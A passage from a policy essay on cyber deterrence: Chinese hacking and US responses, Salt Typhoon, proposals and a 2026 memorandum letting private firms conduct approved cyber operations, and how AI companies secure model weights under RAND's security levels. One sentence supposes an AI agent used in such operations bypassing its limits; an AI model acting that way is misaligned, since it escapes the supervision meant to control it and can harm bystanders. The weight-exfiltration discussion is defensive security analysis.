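### Why the intrusions fell

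The security firm FireEye published the most widely cited figures in June 2016. It had identified 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. Active intrusions per month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye dated the notable decline to mid-2014, just after the indictment but more than a year before the pledge.

The timing makes it unlikely that the pledge caused the whole decline. The indictment could have started it, and the threat of sanctions could have added pressure later. But the security firm Mandiant had already drawn a lot of unwelcome attention to Unit 61398 with a long report in February 2013, so private attribution may have contributed too.

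Changes inside China are another possible explanation. Xi had been running an anti-corruption campaign since late 2012, and military hackers who stole secrets for companies in their spare time were an obvious target. At the end of 2015 he also reorganised the army and put many of its cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. He may have wanted to bring the hackers under control whatever the Americans did. The reorganisation came too late to explain a decline that began in 2014, but preparations for it and the anti-corruption campaign could have had an earlier effect. If Xi already wanted fewer freelance thefts, he avoided sanctions by pledging something he partly intended to do anyway.

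The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it warned that the remaining groups were more focused and still successful. Much of the commercial spying seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more careful. Some attacks continued almost without a break. The security firm CrowdStrike reported attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after it. A later American indictment, which Soesanto quotes, describes hackers installing malware at an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey about a month after the pledge and later stealing its data. Soesanto considers the agreement effectively dead by November 2018. Priscilla Moriuchi, who once led the National Security Agency's work on East Asian cyber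 threats, doubted that China had ever taken it seriously.

These explanations are compatible. An indictment can lead a group to switch to quieter methods without stopping its theft. Each attack then takes more work, because the group has to select targets carefully and replace tools more often. That would count as a partial success for the Americans, but FireEye's figures do not show whether groups stole less or only became quieter.

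The threat probably contributed to the decline and helped produce the pledge. Conditions were favourable because Washington made a narrow demand, had not yet imposed the penalty it threatened, and faced a Chinese leader who wanted his visit to go well. Even then, the benefit lasted perhaps three years at most.

### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese hacking group that broke into telephone and internet companies in the United States and many other countries. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks* reports at least nine victims among American telecoms. The hackers intercepted communications of senior political figures and reached the systems that handle government wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

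On 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration left office, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company that it said was directly involved in the intrusions and had ties to the Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon and Hacker Associated with Treasury* (2025) also announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker involved in a separate breach of the Treasury's own network. The announcement was Washington's first formal attribution of Salt Typhoon, but the sanctions penalised a contractor and not the ministry.

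The Trump administration planned to go further by sanctioning the ministry and more of its contractors. In early December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in a story carried by Firstpost, that the administration had put the plan "on hold" to protect a trade truce Trump and Xi had reached on 30 October. According to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025), the main exchange was that the United States would not impose 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods and China would hold off on a licensing system for exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. China also agreed to ease existing controls on rare earths, gallium, germanium and other materials (Fortune, 2025).

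The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed current and former officials. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately comment. The newspaper also reported that the administration would not enact major new export controls against China, so the truce appears to have restrained the Commerce Department as well as the Treasury.

The trade talks made the government less likely to act on what it knew. Better forensics could not make up for that, because the Treasury had already been confident enough in its attribution to name a company and connect it with a ministry.

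The decision may have been reasonable. A shortage of rare earths would hurt American car makers, arms manufacturers and electronics firms within months, whereas the benefit of sanctioning a spy ministry was uncertain because earlier sanctions had achieved little. Matt Pearl of the think tank CSIS told Axios (*How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, 2025) that earlier administrations had also softened their treatment of China during economic negotiations. He said indictments, visa restrictions and cyber operations remained available, but thought a lasting pause would be unfortunate.

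Joseph Nye expected entanglement to restrain attackers, because an attack would damage an economy they depended on. In this case, entanglement restrained the country that wanted to punish the attacker. Other governments that have something the United States badly needs may conclude that they too can spy on the country at little risk.

Defence against Salt Typhoon also weakened in November 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission voted to roll back security rules for telecoms that it had adopted after the intrusions. In December, investigators found signs that the group had compromised email accounts of congressional staff, including some who worked for the House committee on China, though it remained unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the messages (ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*). In September 2026 two senators proposed new security practices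 and certification for telecoms, but both would be voluntary (The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

The administration has been more willing to disrupt Chinese hackers than to sanction the ministry. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms run by a group called QTFY. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes a Chinese front company that had operated since at least 2018 and ran more than two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. The Justice Department had to correct its announcement of the seizure. According to Stanciuc (2026), *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, the department first described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as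 victims, then called them targets and said that only some of the targets had been breached. Such mistakes make it easier for China to dismiss accurate accusations.

In October the FBI seized seven domains from hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. In September 2024 the FBI had dismantled a botnet of more than 200,000 devices linked to the company. The Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025, and Britain did so that December. The company called the sanctions baseless. An FBI affidavit showed that some of its tools had remained accessible after the first takedown, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. The company may have lost customers or spent more on concealment because of the penalties, but they did not put its hacking tools out of use.

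### The case against cyber deterrence

Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zürich, thinks there is a more basic problem than weak penalties. Scholars have applied ideas from nuclear strategy and criminology to cyberspace without knowing how the people who run cyber operations make decisions. Those people's records are secret, so researchers cannot tell whether an attacker who held back was afraid, busy, incompetent or never interested. If researchers count every attack that did not happen as a success for deterrence, nothing can prove the theory wrong.

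He also questions what governments are trying to deter. A policy against all hostile cyber activity would cover everything from a nuisance attack on a website to sabotaging a power station, and no government could credibly threaten to punish all of it. Military planners have not agreed on where to draw the line either. In an American war game in 2011, one team suffered cyber attacks before the conventional fighting began and chose not to retaliate because it did not think them serious enough. When the same team considered using cyber attacks itself, it held back for fear that the other side would respond with nuclear weapons. The team judged the same kind of attack so differently depending on who launched it that it is hard to believe the two sides in a real crisis would read each other's signals correctly.

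He concludes from the public evidence that governments can change how adversaries operate and halt a particular operation, but cannot change whom they target or stop a long campaign. He suggests that real deterrence would require states to abandon international law and make individual hackers suffer, by harassing them and their families for years or even killing them. He expects many lawyers, policymakers and researchers to find this unlawful and morally despicable. He gives no example of it working against state hackers, and adversaries could do the same to American operators. Still, the proposal suggests that he thinks present penalties fall far short of what deterrence requires.

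Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue in the 2017 article *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that the United States should replace threats with continuous operations, which they call persistent engagement. A nuclear threat succeeds if nobody uses a nuclear weapon, but in cyberspace both sides are active every day, mostly below the level that would justify a military response. An adversary can gain a great deal from many small intrusions without triggering punishment. Under persistent engagement, the United States would keep finding its rivals' tools and disrupting their plans, so that the rivals have to spend time defending themselves. Fischerkeller and Harknett think that adding indictments and sanctions to a threat that is not credible only lengthens "a menu of weak options".

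Cyber Command largely adopted the idea in 2018. Soesanto takes it more seriously than he takes most cyber deterrence theory, but he still finds a gap between the theory and what the command is known to have done. Its publicly known operations were separate strikes, each timed to interrupt a specific campaign, while the theory calls for constant pressure. Secret operations might fill the gap, and might also mean Washington responded to Salt Typhoon more forcefully than the public knows, but outsiders cannot evaluate operations they know nothing about. If an adversary recovers each time, the United States would also have to keep paying for new operations indefinitely, whereas a threat that worked would cost little to maintain.

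### Who is deterred, and from what

Defenders of deterrence reply that the sceptics ask too general a question. *Why does cyber deterrence fail, and when might it succeed?* (Uribe, Bonin and colleagues, 2020), a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, argues that whether deterrence works depends on the adversary, the act and the circumstances. For instance, it distinguishes between deterring an enemy from planting malware in an electricity network and deterring it from using that malware to cause a power cut. Planting malware is quiet and looks much like ordinary spying, whereas a power cut harms civilians and invites a military response, so the same enemy might plant the malware but be afraid to use it.

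A 2018 US government report made a similar distinction. It claimed that the United States was in a strong position to deter cyber attacks serious enough to count as a use of force, but acknowledged significant difficulty deterring lesser ones. Uribe and colleagues think even this division is too crude, since states deliberately pursue important gains below the threshold. Researchers also interpret the same history differently. Nye regarded several attacks between 2011 and 2015 as possible failures of deterrence but noted that all had limited effects on national security, while the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider thought American responses in those years had made later threats more credible.

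Soesanto's objection still applies to the claim about major attacks, which may be absent because nobody wanted to start a war, with or without a threat of retaliation. But the argument for looking at particular adversaries and acts does not depend on that claim, and it fits the two Chinese cases fairly well. The companies Washington threatened in 2015 were much easier to punish economically than the ministry Salt Typhoon spied for. The companies had gained commercially from the thefts and wanted access to American customers and banks. The ministry sells nothing to Americans, and Salt Typhoon was gathering political and military intelligence for it, much as its rivals do.

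This comparison was made after both outcomes were known, and the cases differ in other ways. China was more willing to use rare earths as leverage in 2025 than ten years earlier, so a threat over commercial theft might have stalled in the same trade talks. Contractors also complicate the comparison. Firms such as Integrity Technology Group work for Chinese intelligence but also have owners, employees and sometimes outside customers, which should make them easier to punish than a ministry. Yet 21 months after the Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, the FBI had to seize domains used by hackers working for the company.

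## Whether only governments may strike back

When the US government put its sanctions over Salt Typhoon on hold, American law still barred the telephone companies the group had hacked from hacking back. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Cooley, notes that businesses, scholars and politicians have long argued over this limit, since companies hold most of the world's online infrastructure and have to defend it.

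### The case for a government monopoly

People who think only governments should punish attackers usually give five reasons. Companies may blame the wrong party, they cannot manage escalation, they lack public authority, they answer to shareholders, and a state may be held responsible for what its companies do.

A company that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack may wipe a server that belongs to another victim. It also lacks the intercepted messages and informants that help a government identify who ordered the attack, and it could not lawfully collect most of that evidence.

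Large security firms sometimes see more than governments do, though. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by watching how people used its own product, and Google could count hundreds of hacking groups using one proxy network in a week. The US government also buys some of its tracing ability from companies. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a federal centre against online scams, announced in November 2026, runs on a platform built and maintained by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs. But these firms see the attack itself much better than they see who ordered it, and a firm with good evidence can give it to a government. Their knowledge is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't entitle them to retaliate.

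Escalation is harder for a company to manage than for a government, because the company does not know what else its government is doing. It might disable a server that an intelligence agency is secretly monitoring, or attack a Chinese contractor during the week of a trade summit. If the other side retaliates, the company has no diplomats to explain that the matter is closed.

Governments misjudge the risk of escalation too, as the American war game of 2011 suggested. The risk also depends on the target. Microsoft has spent years seizing botnets from criminals without starting an international crisis, and few governments would risk a conflict over a ransomware gang. Attacking a foreign intelligence service is more dangerous because it is an attack on a state. The risk of escalation is therefore a strong reason to stop companies from attacking foreign intelligence services, but a much weaker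 reason to stop them from attacking criminal gangs.

One argument for leaving retaliation to governments comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke supposed that without a government everyone would have the right to punish offenders, but that people are too partial to judge their own cases fairly, so they do better to leave this to a common judge. A hacked company that strikes back is judging its own case, and whoever it attacks gets no hearing beforehand and has nobody to appeal to afterwards.

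Governments don't always offer a hearing either. The Commerce Department crippled Fujian Jinhua long before any verdict. A government can also delegate its authority. The US Constitution lets Congress grant "letters of marque and reprisal", which once licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. Contractors already help prepare military cyber operations. In *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, La Rue (2022) argued that contractors should support every phase of these operations under US Cyber Command, as long as the operations were short and stayed below the level of open war. So a company needs permission before it punishes anyone, but that doesn't mean only government employees may carry out the punishment.

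A company's duty to its shareholders could distort its choice of targets. An AI company that accused a competitor of copying its model would gain from crippling that competitor, whether or not the accusation was true. The profit motive also makes a company's threats less credible, because a punisher has to follow through even when retaliating loses money, and a board may decide to drop the matter.

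In practice, shareholders seem more likely to hold companies back than to urge them on. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, finds little enthusiasm in industry for striking back and says that most chief executives and boards do not regard fighting Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Russia's Federal Security Service as their company's business. Governments also have competing interests, which is why the Salt Typhoon sanctions gave way to a trade deal. Unlike a company, though, a government can claim to weigh the interests of a whole country, and voters can remove it if they disagree.

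Of the five reasons, state responsibility depends most on law. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for what private people do only if it directs or controls them. It must also not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. If Congress legalized private retaliation and then ignored the damage, foreign governments would have grounds to complain. The National (2026) predicts that a bill to license private hackers would provoke this sort of backlash from countries that feel American companies are violating their sovereignty. Foreign courts may also become involved. The UK Supreme Court recently held, in *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi*, that foreign states that hack people in Britain have no immunity from civil claims there.

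Closer supervision does not solve this problem, because Washington could plausibly disown a company that acted alone but hardly a contractor following written orders. A government that approves private operations is as responsible for them as if its own staff had carried them out, although it can at least choose which operations to approve.

The five reasons concern who should decide to attack, but none shows that government employees must carry out the attack. Recent proposals would let private parties do that work, and they differ mainly in how much of the decision they would also hand over.

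### Bills that would license private attackers

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in 2017, would have let a company under attack enter the attacker's computer to identify him, interrupt the attack or study his methods. The company would have had a defence if prosecutors charged it with hacking, but an American whose computer it entered could still have sued. It would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data or endangered public safety. The bill also expressly allowed beacons, which would have removed the legal doubt about them. Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but Congress never passed it.

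The bill was mostly about denial and attribution, since it gave victims no right to hurt an attacker once the danger had passed. Its weakness was that it let the victim choose the target. Notifying the FBI would have recorded the decision, but it would not have made the company more likely to choose the right target.

With letters of marque, by contrast, a public official names the enemy. In the age of sail, a privateer posted a bond, captured enemy ships and kept a share of their value once a court had ruled the capture lawful. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving the practice against overseas scam operations. Congress.wiki's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) summarises his bill as letting licensed people seize the persons or property of those the president considers part of a cybercrime conspiracy, who could in some cases include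 a foreign government. Schweikert says the federal government has not issued such letters since the War of 1812, apart from what he calls an unusual example, a Goodyear blimp commissioned to hunt submarines in the Second World War.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a broader bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in the US Senate on 15 July 2026. It would let the president commission private hackers against any foreign person, group or entity that he had identified as responsible for attacks on Americans or as a sponsor of them. The target would also have to appear in a public registry. The definition of a target has no exception for governments. Lee said that privateers would raid "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries", according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026).

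Once the president had issued a letter, its holder could use malware and "all means reasonably necessary" against the listed target's property outside the United States, without needing approval for each operation. The president could set qualifications for holders but would not have to. Holders would have to post a bond in whatever amount the president thought sufficient, log their activities and keep the records for five years. There would be no equivalent of the old prize court to review seizures.

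The financial terms are unclear. The president could claim up to 15 per cent of recovered assets for a bounty fund, and an informant without a letter could receive up to 5 per cent. Lee spoke of privateers "splitting the profits with the federal government", but one purpose of the bill is to return stolen money to victims. The bill does not specify how victims and privateers would divide the remainder.

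An AI company might gain less from the bill than its wide definition of targets suggests. Privateers would tend to go after criminals with cryptocurrency to seize. A spy agency that had copied model weights would be dangerous to attack and have nothing comparable to take. The privateer could delete the copy, but would earn nothing for it unless the president offered a bounty. The objection about escalation also applies fully to the bill, because it would let private firms attack foreign state agencies without case-by-case approval.

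Lee's bill would also bar lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorised, though a foreign court would have no reason to respect that. By September, *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) described the bill as "going nowhere".

### How the August 2026 memorandum works

The administration had been moving in the same direction by other means. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, it promised companies incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the strategy did not authorise companies to conduct cyber operations for the government, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, later confirmed this. A presidential memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), gave that authorisation on 12 August.

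The memorandum covers two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", a company secretly enters a computer, without the owner's permission, to collect information. In a "cyber effects operation", it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. Both would normally be crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Suppose a foreign gang steals files from an AI company. The company can contract with a security firm that has joined the programme, without joining itself, and give that firm the evidence from its network. The firm traces the files to a rented server abroad and prepares a proposal to delete them, which it submits to the National Coordination Center, a federal body set up in 2025 to fight international crime. Other departments check that the operation would not interfere with their work. If an American might be involved, the Justice Department reviews whether the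 operation needs a judge's permission.

Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, then decide. They must coordinate with each other, review every proposal, and give the firm written approval and direction before it acts. If the firm later discovers that the server is in Ohio, it must stop, limit how much of any collected information it keeps, and notify the centre.

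Participating firms sign a contract with one of the two departments, undergo vetting, and are re-evaluated at least once a year. The departments may also require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a firm forfeits if it breaches the contract. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* describes the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum only allows the departments to require one. A $1 million bond would matter to a small specialist firm but hardly to a large defence contractor.

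The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or likely to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Because the limit applies only to likely results, they may still approve an operation with a small chance of such a result. The limit also does not cover lesser harms. The same policy group asks, for example, how officials will assess the risk to a cloud service that the target shares with ordinary customers. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, add that the memorandum does not settle whether someone more senior could approve an operation that the directors may not.

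Companies would thus carry out the operations, but the government would keep the authority to approve them. Cooley calls this hacking back in the title of its briefing. *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, WilmerHale, more accurately describes a framework for operations that contractors support.

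This arrangement addresses several of the objections to private punishment. Officials with access to intelligence check the company's attribution. The consultation includes the State Department, the Treasury, the military and the intelligence agencies, so someone should notice if a proposed attack would disrupt a negotiation. Cooper and Chertoff find the consultation notable because the first Trump administration abolished an earlier consultation process in 2018 to let military commanders act more freely.

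Commercial motives are harder to remove. Victims can make agreements with participating firms, so the richest victims may get the most proposals written on their behalf. The government has to be told about these agreements and can reject any proposal, but it can approve only operations that someone has proposed.

Authority and execution may also be harder to separate during an operation. An operator inside a foreign network might find a second server not mentioned in the proposal and have minutes to decide what to do. The attacker may notice him and leave if he has to wait for written approval, but if he can act without it, the company is making some of the decisions. American policy limits how far contractors may perform "inherently governmental functions", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how much discretion companies will have within an approved operation, which will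 determine how much control the government keeps.

Speed is one reason to prefer approval by officials to a court order. Steptoe, also a law firm, doubts that American courts can approve effective operations quickly enough or with enough technical expertise. But a judge is independent of the administration, unlike the two directors, who work for it. Cooper and Chertoff say it is still an open question whether some of the directors' operations will also need a judge's approval.

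Other countries may make similar arrangements. In July 2026 the British think tank RUSI published a collection edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) with a chapter on legal mechanisms for using companies to expand British offensive operations. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources and personnel 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. That is very little time to revise a national law, so the revision was probably not a response to the memorandum, but it would make it easier for Beijing to call on its own companies.

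### Gangs, contractors and spy services

A company may propose an operation only against a "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organization". The definition covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, the US government or US interests, unless the group is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials must assume that neither exception applies unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection to a foreign government.

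Criminals whom a state merely tolerates are clearly eligible. A ransomware gang that operates from Russia because the police leave it alone is not part of the Russian government, and the government may not be directing it at all. The same is true of a gang that receives money or protection from officials. Even a gang that sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service remains eligible, because the exclusion requires the government to direct it "wholly". The presumption makes no difference in that case, because the officials who approve attacks could have perfect proof of the occasional orders and still approve an attack on the gang.

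Hardy criticises the memorandum for excluding the state-linked actors who do the most damage, but the wording excludes fewer of them than he suggests. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even reflect a wish to attack groups that hostile states use as proxies, because their links to those states are often hard to prove.

Contractors such as Integrity Technology Group fall between private groups and government agencies. Even clear proof that the company hacks for Chinese intelligence would not show that the government runs the whole business. An American company could therefore propose an attack on the contractor, on the wording alone. China might see that as little different from an attack on the ministry the contractor works for.

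A foreign intelligence service that sends its own officers to steal from an AI company is outside the programme, at least once the United States has clear intelligence of who they are. Until then, the presumption makes them eligible targets. A lack of evidence therefore widens the list of possible targets, whereas officials usually need better evidence to do something more dangerous.

In an invented example, ten foreign groups have attacked American companies, and three of them are secretly units of a state service. American intelligence has clearly identified only one of the three. The memorandum would make the other nine groups eligible, including two state units. If the rule instead required clear intelligence that a group was independent, and such intelligence existed for four of the seven real gangs, only those four would be eligible. That rule would exclude every state unit, but also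 three gangs. The drafters chose to reach more criminals at a higher risk of hitting a government by mistake. A foreign government that lost its servers this way would not care that the rule had allowed American officials to assume the group was independent.

The consultation should catch some of these mistakes. Eligibility does not guarantee approval, because officials must also consider other American interests. They will also have a framework, partly in a classified annex, for confirming that a target is criminal. But the consultation can work only if the agency that knows who the target really is shares that information. An agency that has secretly penetrated a foreign spy unit may be reluctant to explain why a company should leave that unit alone.

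The GTG-1002 campaign would be a difficult case because neither Anthropic's attribution nor MITRE ATT&CK's more cautious one shows that the group was part of the Chinese state or took all its orders from it. Without clear intelligence showing one or the other, officials would have to treat a suspected Chinese espionage team as a criminal gang.

For AI companies, the programme is most useful against thieves motivated by money. The White House's summary of the memorandum emphasises ransomware, fraud and sextortion, but Baker McKenzie (2026) lists economic espionage among the common examples of cyber-enabled crime. If a gang copied a company's model weights to sell them, a participating firm could, with federal approval, lawfully delete the copy from the gang's server. Deletion would not contain the theft if the gang had kept another copy or already found a buyer, which might well be a state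 that the programme cannot act against.

### Liability and pay

Companies that take part would face considerable legal risk. The memorandum appears to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has directly ruled on whether this exemption protects a private firm acting for such an agency. Federal agencies have usually conducted their own botnet takedowns with a court order or with foreign partners, so judges have had few chances to rule on how far the exemption extends.

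Federal prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a firm for doing what the Justice Department had told it to do, but state prosecutors and private plaintiffs might still bring cases. The Supreme Court recently held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity from lawsuits for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. If a firm deletes the wrong files, a court would therefore have to examine exactly what the directors approved. Cooper and Chertoff give particular attention to firms that use AI agents, because an agent that bypasses its limits would be acting outside government supervision, and the firm could be liable for the results.

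American approval does not protect employees from foreign law either. If an employee in Virginia breaks into a server in the Netherlands, Dutch prosecutors could charge him, and he might have to avoid travelling there. The United States puts Chinese and Russian hackers in the same position when it indicts them. The memorandum also leaves open who would pay for damage to bystanders and whether ordinary insurance would cover it.

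Taking part could expose a company's secrets as well. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, warns that if an operation leads to a criminal trial, the prosecution may have to disclose evidence that reveals the company's tools and staff. Attackers may also retaliate against the companies involved.

The memorandum also does not specify what participants would earn. Cooper and Chertoff expect later contract offers to cover payment, because federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting free work. Hardy sees no apparent financial incentive and doubts the programme will attract the people it needs, though he accepts that the FBI and the military lack the capacity to pursue most criminal groups. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, thinks executives at companies large enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept such ill-defined risks.

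The firms that do apply may therefore be defence contractors and small offensive-security businesses, as Cooper and Chertoff also expect. These firms already know how to work under government supervision. But the companies that see the most attacker behaviour, such as Google, Microsoft and the AI companies, also have the most foreign customers to lose. They may prefer to supply evidence and let somebody else break in.

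### The missing procedures

Many of these questions depended on operating procedures that the two directors had to establish within 60 days, by 11 October 2026. There seems to have been no public sign of them by mid-November. On 21 October, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described a programme that the National Coordination Center had orders to build. The directors may have finished the procedures without publishing them, since the memorandum does not require publication and parts of the process depend on the classified annex. But the directors cannot approve an operation that does not comply with the procedures, so if the procedures are late, no company can lawfully act under the programme yet. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027 and will go to two White House officials, not to the public.

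The same coordination centre has also acquired a unit that keeps the older division of work between companies and government. The Threat Disruption Center, announced in November 2026, passes information about scams to banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, web hosts and social media companies. They can pause a victim's payment, take down a domain or ban an account under their own terms of service, while government agencies handle prosecutions and court-authorised seizures. The Block's *US launches cybercrime center with TRM Labs to help trace crypto* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, the unit's main private partner, is assured of payment under a $94.66 million contract that runs to August 2027. The unit builds on an FBI operation that, without breaking into foreign computers, warned more than 8,000 victims of cryptocurrency fraud and, by the FBI's own estimate, helped prevent over $500 million in losses.

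## How far AI companies can protect model weights by themselves

Deleting stolen weights from a thief's server does little good if the thief has made another copy, so a company has to prevent the theft. Whether it can depends mostly on who is trying to steal the weights, and the hardest attacker to stop is the intelligence service of a major power.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop.

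| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
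| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Encryption during use, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, tightly restricted suppliers, eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, can both defend against the same intelligence service. An SL4 system should stop the kind of operation that a leading service can carry out more than 100 times a year, while an SL5 system is meant to stop the few operations that get the service's best people and tools. RAND says that an SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

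SL4 would therefore be useful even against a service that could defeat it, because the service would have to use one of its few top-priority operations on the weights instead of on another target, such as a weapons laboratory. This raises C, the cost of attacking. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because a large service has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is secret, so the measures for the upper levels are informed guesses about what would work.

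A company also can't make up for weakness in one place with strength in another. Excellent network security won't protect the weights if somebody leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server or an engineer accepts a bribe. RAND found eight attack methods that were probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has kept out every criminal gang may still lack defences against those eight.

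### Making the weights hard to copy

Someone who already has permission to read the weights is the easiest thief to overlook. Most employees need to run or adjust a model but don't need the file itself. At SL3, a company gives them software that lets them do this work but makes copying the weights difficult, and it requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Some of RAND's experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others called such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good restricted software makes this dispute less important, because researchers can do their jobs without being able to take the model.

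Weights are also easier to protect when they are on fewer machines. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. The speaker expected companies to move them into data centres. A company can guard and monitor a few servers much more closely than laptops that researchers take home every evening.

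Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer at that moment can read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with large models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed it among the field's ten most important tasks.

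Limits on outbound data can slow a thief without blocking answers to customers, because a leading model's weights can fill terabytes while a written answer is tiny. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying it takes 200 days. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody notices, the thief has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing undetected. At 100 gigabytes a day, he would need 20 days and have about an 82 per cent chance. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression can shorten the transfer from months to days. A company that bases its limit on the uncompressed size of the weights will therefore set it too high.

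One of the most heated disputes among RAND's experts was whether such limits are practical. Ten gigabytes holds about three million pages of plain text, enough for a research team but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users, especially if they also want pictures and video. Some experts thought a company could set a useful limit without much harm to its customers, while others thought limits would be ineffective and very disruptive. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so SL4 bans devices near the weights and adds guards.

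Vetting staff is the defence against an intelligence service that recruits or threatens an employee, or gets its own candidate hired. RAND recommends an insider-threat programme at SL3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4, along with vetting of investors and others with influence over the company. An employer can check a candidate's references and criminal record but usually can't find out whether a foreign service has approached him.

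All these measures conflict with how AI companies earn money. They sell access over the internet, so they have to keep copies of the weights on machines that answer customers. At SL5, all other copies would sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. For the copies that serve customers, RAND suggests developing a device that would accept questions and return answers but never release the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

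### Where the companies stand

By March 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that security for model weights was a common element. The companies did not promise to stop every attacker. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, as requiring strong protection against non-state thieves. Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for its next level, ASL-4.

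Anthropic has since claimed to meet roughly that standard. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes its statement that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including those by organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. That covers much of SL3, but the groups Anthropic names do not include a foreign intelligence service.

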